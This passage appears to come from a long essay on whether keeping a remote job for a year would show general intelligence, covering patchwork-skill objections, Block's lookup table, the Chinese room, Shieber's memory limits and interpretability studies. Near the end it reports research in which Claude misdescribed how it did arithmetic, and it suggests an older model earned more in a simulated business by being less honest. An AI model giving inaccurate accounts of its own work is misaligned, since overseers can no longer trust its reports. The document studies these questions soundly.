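In 2013, MIRI imagined a modern version of Descartes' machine, a "Kludge AI" that combined the best narrow programs of the day into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would not be generally intelligent, because it could not necessarily solve fairly arbitrary problems or apply what it had learned in one area to another.

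Psychologists' usual evidence for general ability might not distinguish it from many narrow skills. They infer a general factor in people partly because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But more hardware would probably improve a Kludge AI in many areas at once, so among Kludge AIs with different amounts of hardware, those that did well on one kind of test would also tend to do well on others.

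MIRI also discusses self-driving cars. An AI researcher in the 1960s might well have seen a car as good as Google's as a sign of AGI, since it has to act alone and at speed in a complicated, uncertain world. According to MIRI, Google relied on "cheats" such as precisely mapping almost every road and car park in the country beforehand. The car still had to react to pedestrians, who weren't on the maps, but the maps removed much of what had made driving seem open-ended. A developer could prepare a system for an office job in a similar way, by studying the company's procedures, customers and old support tickets before the system's first day.

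### A program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed how little a program may need to pass a respected test. Their program, which had about 960 lines of code, identified the type of question from keywords. If a question contained both "number" and "sequence", for example, the program treated it as a series to continue. It then tried the patterns most common in IQ tests, such as adding a fixed amount or doubling.

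The program averaged 96 on 12 tests, compared with around 100 for people. It scored up to 112.5 on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding, but only 59 and 60 on its two worst tests. It did poorly on tests of language and general knowledge.

Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read. It had no method for several common types of question, including picture questions, and they gave it the average score of a random guess on questions it could not accept as input. A small change in a question's wording could make it fail.

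Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was a third-year student's project, took about a quarter of a semester, and was meant to show that ordinary IQ tests are unsuitable for machines. A simple program can continue a number series, which is a very good indicator of general ability in people. Computers at the time had difficulty reading distorted letters, though this skill is probably a poor indicator of a person's intelligence. An ability that indicates intelligence in people may therefore not indicate it in a machine, and the same could be true of keeping a job.

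They also note that the program passed tests it had never seen. It could do this because the new tests contained the same few types of question as the old ones. Next month's invoices may likewise be unseen but of a familiar type.

### From the success to the method

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from success on a test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The argument is that a generally intelligent system would pass, this system passed, and so it is generally intelligent. In the same way, an empty cookie jar doesn't show who took the cookies. A system may have passed by using a general method or one that works only on that test.

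One of his examples is a puzzle about a chequered board of 64 squares. Two opposite corners, which are the same colour, are cut off, and the solver must say whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares if each domino covers two adjacent squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A quicker way is to notice that a domino always covers one square of each colour, while the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer, so one cannot tell from the answer alone which method the solver used.

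But an examiner can learn more by asking about a bigger board. The computer would have to start its search again and would take much longer, while someone who had noticed the colours could answer at once. Roitblat's objection is therefore limited, because an examiner can learn a lot about the method from successes and failures on many related problems, even though a single success reveals little. Roitblat himself wants researchers to design experiments that test whether a competence is general.

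Roitblat also describes how a system could do well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Developers could generate all the grids that fit the test's constraints and pay people to label each one with the rules it might illustrate. The model would then only have to reproduce the labellers' answers. Roitblat has no evidence that anyone did this, but it shows how the test could end up measuring preparation instead of reasoning if developers had a large enough budget.

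### The argument, claim by claim

Applied to the remote-year test, the patchwork objection makes three claims:

1. A patchwork system could do acceptable work in a remote job for a year.
2. A patchwork system is not generally intelligent.
3. An employer who sees only the work cannot tell a patchwork system from a generally intelligent one.

If all of them are true, passing the test does not prove general intelligence.

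Whether a system made of many narrow skills could last a year depends on the job and on how early the developer knows what the job is. Payroll software shows that narrow skills can be enough for a job that consists of one procedure. It is much harder to believe that they would be enough for a product manager's job, where a competitor's announcement can change the whole plan overnight.

It seems obvious that the IQ program, which could handle only a few types of question, lacked general intelligence. It is less obvious that a system with a million narrow skills would lack it, and some researchers think a patchwork of skills that covered everything would have it.

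An employer trying to tell whether a system has many narrow skills or a more general method has more evidence than a single verdict at the end of the year. She sees thousands of pieces of work, some of which require the worker to extend a familiar method to a case nobody planned for. If the system handles those about as well as the routine ones, a stock of prepared answers becomes a poor explanation. A repetitive job has no such cases, so even a careful employer would learn little about how the system does the work.

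The objection refutes the claim that the remote-year test defines general intelligence, or that passing it proves general intelligence, but a pass could still be evidence of it.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

The strength of this evidence depends on how often patchwork systems pass, which depends on how much the developer knew about the job beforehand. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 10% chance of being general and a 90% chance of being a patchwork. She expects a general system to pass 80% of the time. She expects a patchwork to pass 40% of the time if its developer prepared it for the job, and never if the developer did not.

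| How the organisers choose the job | Chance that the patchwork is prepared for it | Chance that the patchwork passes | Belief that the system is general, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| They announce it in advance | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| They draw it from a published list, and the developer has prepared for half the list | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| They draw it at random from all remote jobs, after the developer has handed over the system | 5% | 2% | 82% |

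Among 1,000 such systems, about 100 are general, and 80 of those pass. If the organisers announce the job in advance, 360 of the other 900, the patchworks of narrow skills, also pass, so only 80 of the 440 successful systems are general, or 18%. If they draw the job at random afterwards, only 18 patchworks pass, so 80 of the 98 successful systems are general, or 82%, even though the work could be equally good in both cases.

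These numbers are invented, and the result depends on some more than others. If random jobs are harder for general systems too, and only 60% of those systems pass, the final figure falls only from 82% to 77%. But remote jobs have a lot in common, such as email, spreadsheets and meetings. If this overlap lets patchworks pass 10% of random jobs, the figure falls from 82% to 47%. The organisers could check how often patchworks pass by entering some in the trial.

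*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that general intelligence requires adapting to unforeseen environments, so a test with one specific task cannot detect it, but a test with tasks that neither the system nor its creators know in advance can. McPherson classes Nilsson's employment test as a specific-task test. This seems too harsh when organisers draw the job late, because a job title leaves most of the year's tasks unspecified.

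### Too many combinations to prepare for

Defenders of the test can reply, as Descartes would have, that open-ended work has too many possible situations for anyone to prepare for. A support worker who handles 40 kinds of complaint about 25 products under 10 kinds of contract could face 10,000 combinations, more than many support workers would meet in a year.

The number of combinations is less impressive if the parts don't affect each other, because a developer could then prepare 40 skills for complaints, 25 for products and 10 for contracts, 75 in all, plus a program to combine them. Combinations become an obstacle only when the parts interact. For instance, a refund that is normally correct might be wrong for one product under an old contract, because the company once promised those customers a replacement. A system that gets such cases right without preparation must be doing more than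 picking the right item from a list.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that real jobs are full of such cases. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because people are valuable in that nobody has to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for its next small task. Workers do a hundred things a day that require judgment and local knowledge, and these tasks change daily. Patel concludes that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

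Patel meant this as a reason to doubt that AGI was close, but it is also one of the best arguments for the remote-year test. If he is right, a collection of narrow skills could not pass the test, and any system that did pass must have learned on the job.

He probably overstates it, since some jobs are a fixed set of skills. Developers have also repeatedly found shortcuts through tasks that looked open-ended, as the road maps show. And as computing gets cheaper, more preparation becomes practical, so what was practically impossible in 1637 may now be possible, though expensive. Roitblat points out that a model with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, could store far more ARC patterns than a person could ever learn.

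### A system that can be taught

Nilsson recommended educable systems, but his employment test did not require them. The remote-year test could require them by having the manager assign, a few months into the year, a duty that was not in the job description. She would teach it as she would teach a person, by explaining it, showing an example and correcting the first attempts. A system with a fixed set of skills would fail unless one of those skills happened to fit the new duty.

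The system would have to learn the duty without its developer's help. If engineers write a new tool overnight so that the system can do the duty, the engineers are the ones who learned it. Roitblat describes a similar case with Bongard problems, puzzles that show two groups of six drawings and ask what feature every drawing in one group has and every drawing in the other lacks. Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve a version of these puzzles. He first turned the open question into a choice between two pictures, and he trained the network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. Roitblat attributes most of the system's intelligence to Kharagorgiev because he had already done the hard part.

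So in a work trial, it may matter less how many separate skills a system starts with than who adds the next one.

### Human minds may be patchworks too

MIRI says that most people resemble its Kludge AI in being bad or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at only a few. The human brain may also have a patchwork structure. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) cites research in which intelligence emerges as the brain reorganises neural systems that serve particular tasks, rather than being a separate system. If this is correct, being made of narrow parts can't disqualify a machine without also disqualifying people.

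They go further and propose that AI researchers stop looking for a hidden property called intelligence. Instead, researchers should measure a model's generality, which they define as its expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the score, between 0 and 1, of model M on task t, and Q gives the probability of each task. Generality is the average score across tasks, weighted by these probabilities. On this definition, a patchwork of narrow skills that does well on all the tasks is general, regardless of how it works internally.

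The result depends heavily on which tasks Q includes. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who assumes that a robot will only ever have to play handball and badminton. The robot excels at both but then fails at polo. If Q contained only the first two sports, the robot would get an excellent score for generality. A work trial that uses this definition has the same problem as the calculation above, because the score means little if the developer knew Q in advance.

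### A patchwork that covers everything

Some researchers think that general intelligence could consist of many narrow systems working together. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translation. Together they are general because some of them develop new services when a customer needs something that no existing one can do. This answers the usual complaint about such collections, that someone else has to add each new skill.

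Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI". For example, a network can do financial analysis even if none of its agents can. One agent takes on a financial report. It sends a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then it combines the results.

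They expect economic pressure to produce such networks, because the best general model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. They would recognise a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, across enough different areas. It might arrive gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of distributing the work, and people might not notice at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence arising from networks of specialised AGI agents organised as fully automated companies.

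A network is a fair candidate by Nilsson's standard, because no one person can do every job on his list either, but it is harder to assess in a work trial. If the network adds agents as it needs them, its membership may change every week, and a rule against replacing the model halfway through the year would disqualify it. The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the people do only narrow or physical tasks and the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. The employer would need to see who was doing each task, because otherwise the developer could secretly hire a person for every task that is difficult for the agents.

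A network that has a skill for every present task is different from one that can produce new skills. They would do equally well until the work changed. The network with fixed skills would then get steadily worse, while the other would recover. Drexler's services qualify as general because they include the ability to create new services, which is close to what Nilsson meant by an educable system.

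### Do present models transfer their skills?

A single current language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and its developers did not write a separate program for each task, as they would for a Kludge AI. Drexler had expected separate specialised systems and acknowledged the difference in a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. But a single model could still have learned its skills separately, in which case it might do badly on tasks it had not practised.

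Patel suspected in December 2025 that this was largely true. He pointed to the many companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or create financial models in Excel. He also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that benchmark improvements partly reflect billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts for questions and sample answers. Patel argued that training models on such skills in advance would be pointless if they were about to learn on the job as people do.

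A developer might reply that teaching a skill once and copying it is cheaper than having every copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs also require skills specific to one company. His evidence is about what developers spend money on, and it doesn't measure what models can do without the practice. Developers may be paying to teach skills that models could pick up on their own, just as people take courses in things they could have worked out for themselves.

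Test results suggest that skills do transfer, but unevenly. The much shorter time horizons that METR found for visual computer use are hard to explain if performance depends mostly on one general ability. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI did not reliably do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is weaker evidence against a general ability than it seems, because votes partly reward style, and a general ability may not show up in a comparison of models that all have a lot of it, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players.

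Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.6 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business after some business training was removed. This comparison comes closer to an experiment, and it suggests that at least part of the older model's success came from training for that kind of work. However, the newer model may have been just as skilled and earned less only because it was more honest.

Epoch AI's October trial supports both sides. Developers are unlikely to have prepared their models for Epoch's particular standards, but the best models still met most of the requirements. A system with only a patchwork of narrow skills would have done much worse, just as the IQ program did no better than chance on question types it had no method for. Yet Epoch would not have accepted any of the work unchanged, which suggests that the models' skills transferred only partly.

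If present models are somewhere between a patchwork and a general system, the calculation above needs a third group. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general, 600 are patchworks and 300 transfer their skills only in part, and that 20% of this last group would keep a job drawn at random. Then 80 general systems, 12 patchworks and 60 partly general systems would pass. The chance that a system that passed is fully general would be 53%, down from 82% in the earlier calculation. Most of the remaining doubt would be about the partly general systems, which had learned some of the job but might not manage a very different one.

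## Whether right behaviour is enough for understanding

Suppose a system keeps every job in the trial, including jobs nobody could have prepared it for, and its skills transfer as well as a person's. Some philosophers would still deny that this proves it is intelligent. They think intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so two workers could do the same things all year while only one of them understood any of it.

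### Block's machine

The best-known argument for this view uses a giant look-up table, which Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). An interrogator can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through everything an interrogator could type first and write one sensible reply to each opening. They do the same for everything the interrogator could type next, and so on until they have covered a full hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply.

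Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything, but it only matches and copies text, so he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block accepts that engineers could instead build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems. That machine's intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is, however much their parents did to develop it.

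Block wanted to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition is his improved version of the Turing test. It removes the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and it refers to a capacity so that an intelligent person who is paralysed still counts. The machine has that capacity without being intelligent, so the definition is wrong. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

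Block rules out only one way of producing the behaviour. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing, but he doesn't think he needs to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

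Block uses the case of Jones to answer the objection that he is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but he does it by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop calling him a genius, and they would be using the word in its ordinary sense. The developer Bob's employer presumably changed its mind about him in the same way when it found out who was writing his code.

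### The Chinese room

People often confuse Block's machine with the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in his own language. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rule book to look up the characters by their shapes and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. Searle says the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running a program understands no more than he does.

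Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes the argument the story is meant to support. Programs are purely formal, meaning they handle symbols only by their shape. Rules about shapes are not enough to give symbols meaning, but minds have thoughts that mean something. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Block objects to one very simple procedure, while Searle objects to programs in general. A machine that worked out its replies could satisfy Block if its processing were rich enough, and he says he would call some symbol-manipulating systems intelligent. Improving the program could not satisfy Searle, because the result would still be a program.

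The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Daniel Dennett adds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. If a language model needs 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce one word, a man doing one step per second would take over 6,000 years to write that word, which is too slow to meet the deadlines of a job.

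Dennett concludes that a fast system and a slow one can have different powers even if they run the same program, since only the fast one can guide a body through the real world or answer a customer before she gives up. Searle could accept this and imagine a faster man. His argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system, and speed doesn't obviously change that. But the speed required does weaken the story's appeal, because a man who does 200 billion sums for each word is much harder to imagine than a man with a rule book.

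### A table for a year's work

Block's example lasts an hour. We can estimate how large his table would have to be for a remote job that lasts a year.

Suppose the worker receives 5,000 words a day in emails, documents and chat messages, or 1.25 million words in 250 working days. Suppose also that each word carries only one bit of surprise, which means that on average it could have gone one of two equally likely ways. Each new word then doubles the number of histories that the table has to cover. By the end of the year it needs about

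2^1,250,000 ≈ 10^376,000

entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the table would run out after 266 words, about 25 minutes into the first morning.

One bit per word is a low estimate. Shieber uses five, based on Claude Shannon's measurements of English, and this would raise the number of entries to about 10^1,880,000.

Block suggested shrinking his table by having the programmers use Basic English, which has only 850 words, or by combining a modest table with conversational tricks, since people also get bored and misread questions. He admitted that such savings only postpone the problem. For a year's table to fit within 10^80 entries, the job could contain only about 266 bits of unpredictable information, or roughly one unexpected yes or no per working day. Even payroll is less predictable than that, because hours and salaries change.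 Payroll software handles this by doing arithmetic instead of storing an answer for every possible month.

The table is so large because the right reply in November may depend on anything anyone has said since January. If the worker could answer each message without knowing about the others, the table would have to cover only single messages. For messages of 50 words, at one bit per word, that is about 10^15 entries, which a large data centre might be able to store but no team could write. At five bits per word it is about 10^75, which is again far too many to store.

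So a real system that lasts the year in a job with a history can't store a reply for every situation. It must compress what it has learned into something far smaller than a list of cases and compute most of its replies when it needs them. This rules out Block's machine, but not a patchwork of narrow skills, which also computes its replies.

### Shieber's reply

Stuart Shieber agrees with Block that passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, because Block's machine is conceivable. But Shieber argues that a test can still expose the machine if we accept a proof with a tiny chance of error.

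He first generalises from the questions a judge asks to all the questions she could have asked. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the red region very probably covers at least half of the board. Suppose a general capacity means being able to respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. By the same reasoning, a system without that capacity would have less than about one chance in 500 of responding sensibly to three quarters of 100 lines chosen at random. With 1,000 lines, the chance falls to about one in 10^27.

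The second step is about memory. A machine needs little memory to store replies to the questions a judge actually asks, but the memory it needs to have replies ready for half of all possible questions grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. By Shieber's very generous calculation, the universe could hold no more than 10^200 bits. A table of that size would cover only about 140 words of conversation, which takes less than a minute at normal speaking speed.

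*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) refines Shieber's earlier figures. A memory the size of the universe could hold replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. Because signals travel no faster than light, a machine that size could not fetch its replies in time, and allowing for this reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would hold enough for about six seconds, or some 19 words. Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) describes a test of a few seconds as "no Turing Test at all".

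In 1981 Block thought his machine might be physically possible, because matter could be infinitely divisible and the tapes might then fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside is divided. Block later gave up this part of the argument, posting on a web forum as NedBlock (2010) and writing that "Of course the machine is impossible but that is OK". He needed only an imaginary machine because his point was about the concept of intelligence.

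I think Block and Shieber are both right. Block has shown that something unintelligent could pass the test in principle, while Shieber has shown that one kind of unintelligent system will never pass in practice. Shieber adds that he has refuted only Block's argument, and that a better one against the test might exist.

Shieber also points out that such a proof convinces only the person who asks the questions, because she knows that she chose them freely and kept them secret. An onlooker can't tell her conversation from a rehearsed demonstration in which the developer knew the questions beforehand. Similarly, in a work trial, the manager who invented the tasks has better evidence than a reader of the published results, who has to trust that nobody staged the trial.

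### Adding a condition about the inside

At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested a different way to rule out Block's table. He would count the capacity to respond sensibly as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources required. Block's machine doesn't avoid this.

Block replied that the new condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also thought the condition was unclear. If it requires a system to avoid the combinatorial explosion altogether, people might fail, because human brains may only postpone it long enough to cope with ordinary life. If a system only has to postpone it, a lookup table with enough clever tricks might pass.

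Shieber defends the condition as a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorised its answers. His calculation also greatly weakens Block's first reply, because the judge can check the condition without looking inside the system, by talking to it for longer than any possible table could cover. An employer does this within the first hour of ordinary work.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, goes further and questions whether the table would lack intelligence. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind, and an automatic process converts it into a table of its replies to every possible input. Programmers sometimes do this on a small scale to make software faster. Nobody composed these replies, so we can't object that the table merely repeats jokes people wrote for it. If the original program was intelligent,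 McDermott argues, we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is too. He thinks people dismiss it because they look at the simple procedure that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

A defender of Block could answer that the thinking happened when the process worked out the replies, and that the table only plays them back. It's hard to see what could settle this, but a work trial doesn't need to settle it, because no employer will ever test such a table.

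### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work on machine learning, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

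Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument for judging machines the way people judge each other, which was also Turing's approach. With other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". On this view, no single test settles the question, but evidence from conversation and problem-solving accumulates until intelligence is the best explanation for it.

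Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading models had already reached the first two, and they don't require the third because very few people reach it.

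They also reject several extra requirements. Perfect reliability can't be necessary, since people have false memories. A body can't be necessary either, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A model also doesn't have to start tasks unprompted. They compare a model that only responds to prompts to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked.

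The Oracle is a weak comparison for a remote job. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Employers often need this, whether or not he is right about intelligence. A project manager who answered every question accurately but noticed problems only when asked would not keep the job for a year. A work trial can therefore provide evidence about initiative that an olympiad medal can't.

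Daniel Story, another commenter, objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it bias when critics require human abilities such as controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but is more critical of their question than of their argument.

### Are people and models comparable black boxes?

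In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as two black boxes, which we can judge only by their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. He argues that we have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour other than understanding, and that our concept of intelligence came from people. But we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In his view, this mechanism explains what they do, so we don't need to attribute understanding to them. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

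The dispute is older than language models. According to Shieber, the philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the Turing test is evidence of intelligence. Two years later Stalker replied that the machine following a computational procedure explains a pass better than intelligence does, and Moor answered that intelligence is at least as good an explanation.

Vannacci's standard seems too strict, because no machine could meet it. A full account of any machine's mechanism will explain everything it does. If neuroscientists could explain everything people do in the same way, nobody would conclude that people had never understood anything. "It predicts the next token" also describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model does it. A student trying to predict the answers to an exam can memorise old papers or learn the subject. Bergen, one of the four researchers,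 says that "we do not understand why we were successful", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mechanism is already a sufficient explanation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference must use all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to recognise a piece of fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Engineers have built language models to produce text like ours, so he thinks it's reasonable to demand more evidence from a model than from a person who gives the same answer.

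This is right, but it supports stricter tests rather than a refusal to count behaviour as evidence. A suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, or plant the seeds and wait. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about.

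### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for signs of understanding that ordinary tests miss. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

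People who can explain a concept can nearly always use it, and vice versa, but a model can have one ability without the other. But the researchers found this by giving the models more tasks, without looking inside them, and an employer could have found it by asking for a poem.

Other work examines a model's internal processing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. A system that had simply stored the answer would not have behaved this way.

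They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. It had really calculated the answer, but its account of how was wrong. A manager who checks a worker's understanding by asking for an explanation could therefore be misled even when the work is correct.

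Vafa, Chang and colleagues obtained a more negative result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict where a planet would go next, then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense. The model was small and trained only on orbits, so the result is weak evidence about what a large language model knows of physics. But it is a real case of the problem Roitblat described, in which a system's success doesn't show what method it used.

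These studies used models that are now old. Together, they suggest that models compute their answers, sometimes through steps that a person would recognise and sometimes by methods that work only within a limited range. On this evidence, models are neither lookup tables nor copies of human minds.

### If it makes no difference to the work

Suppose two workers have done exactly the same work for a year, and someone says that only one of them understood it. The claim could mean several things.

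Two workers who behaved the same way all year could still differ in understanding, in the sense that they would have acted differently if the year had gone differently. Two bookkeepers may both balance the accounts every month, even if only one of them could have coped with a change to the tax rules in June. The difference didn't affect the year's work only because the rules happened to stay the same. A manager might assign a new duty partway through the year to find out whether a system can be taught, and that would also test for this kind of understanding.

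The claim could also be Searle's, that the words mean something to one worker and nothing to the other. When one writes that a shipment is late, she is thinking about a shipment, while the other only produces the right symbols. If this difference never affects behaviour, no work trial can detect it, however long, and an employer loses nothing by ignoring it. Someone might still care about it, for example because they think only a being with thoughts of its own can deserve thanks or blame. Dennett would doubt that any such hidden difference exists. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he writes that we should be able to observe thinking, at least indirectly, through its effects in the world.

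Block's claim is about the process that produces behaviour, and in his example the process matters as soon as the test ends. If programmers could build a table for a job of exactly 250 days, the machine would work flawlessly for all 250 and the employer would have every reason to renew the contract, but on the 251st day the machine would be unable to reply to anything.

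## Changing the criterion after a machine meets it

If an AI system kept a remote job for a year, some people who had accepted the test beforehand would probably decide it was the wrong test. Critics call this moving the goalposts. People have done it with several earlier criteria, and sometimes they were right to, because the machine that met the criterion could do far less than they had expected of such a machine.

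### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess the supreme intellectual game. They wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

A little later they cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, a device that works as differently from a human player as a wheel does from a leg. It might play excellent chess, and perhaps be very simple, without teaching anyone much about how people think. But they saw no sign of such a device.

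The mathematician I. J. Good was more confident in 1976. He wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence, by which he meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. If someone asked it for a game, it might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

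In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, so it was the kind of trick that Newell, Shaw and Simon had described. Hofstadter had changed his mind the year before, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised it didn't.

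Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won its match. It also credits Hofstadter with the general complaint that whenever machines acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill so that humans can stay special. Hofstadter had downgraded chess himself, but he had a better reason, because his 1979 view implied that the winning program would also be able to discuss poetry, and Deep Blue couldn't.

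### A quiz show and the bar exam

IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy* in 2011. The quiz is full of puns and obscure facts, so winning it seemed to require understanding language, which chess did not. Critics gave two different reasons for not being impressed. Adams and colleagues objected that Watson couldn't move to other work without reprogramming. The philosopher John Searle wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Watson had not understood the questions or its own answers, and did not know that it had won.

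A version of Watson that could also learn insurance work would have satisfied Adams and colleagues but not Searle. Searle had been making the same objection since 1980, when he described the Chinese room, so he did not invent it in response to Watson's quiz win.

Exams lasted less time as a criterion. Ten years after MIRI proposed vocational exams as a version of the employment test, GPT-4 did very well on the US bar exam, one of the harder ones. But it could not do a lawyer's job, and language models of the time were notorious for citing court cases that did not exist. This is a good reason to trust exams less, but it does not weaken Nilsson's original proposal, which was about the jobs themselves.

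### The Turing test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the imitation game in roughly the form Turing had in mind for his forecast. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the machine was GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

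Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 36% of games, so interrogators were right 64% of the time, still below the 70% in Turing's forecast. But ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, also passed in 23% of games, so five minutes with an ordinary interrogator is evidently not a very demanding test.

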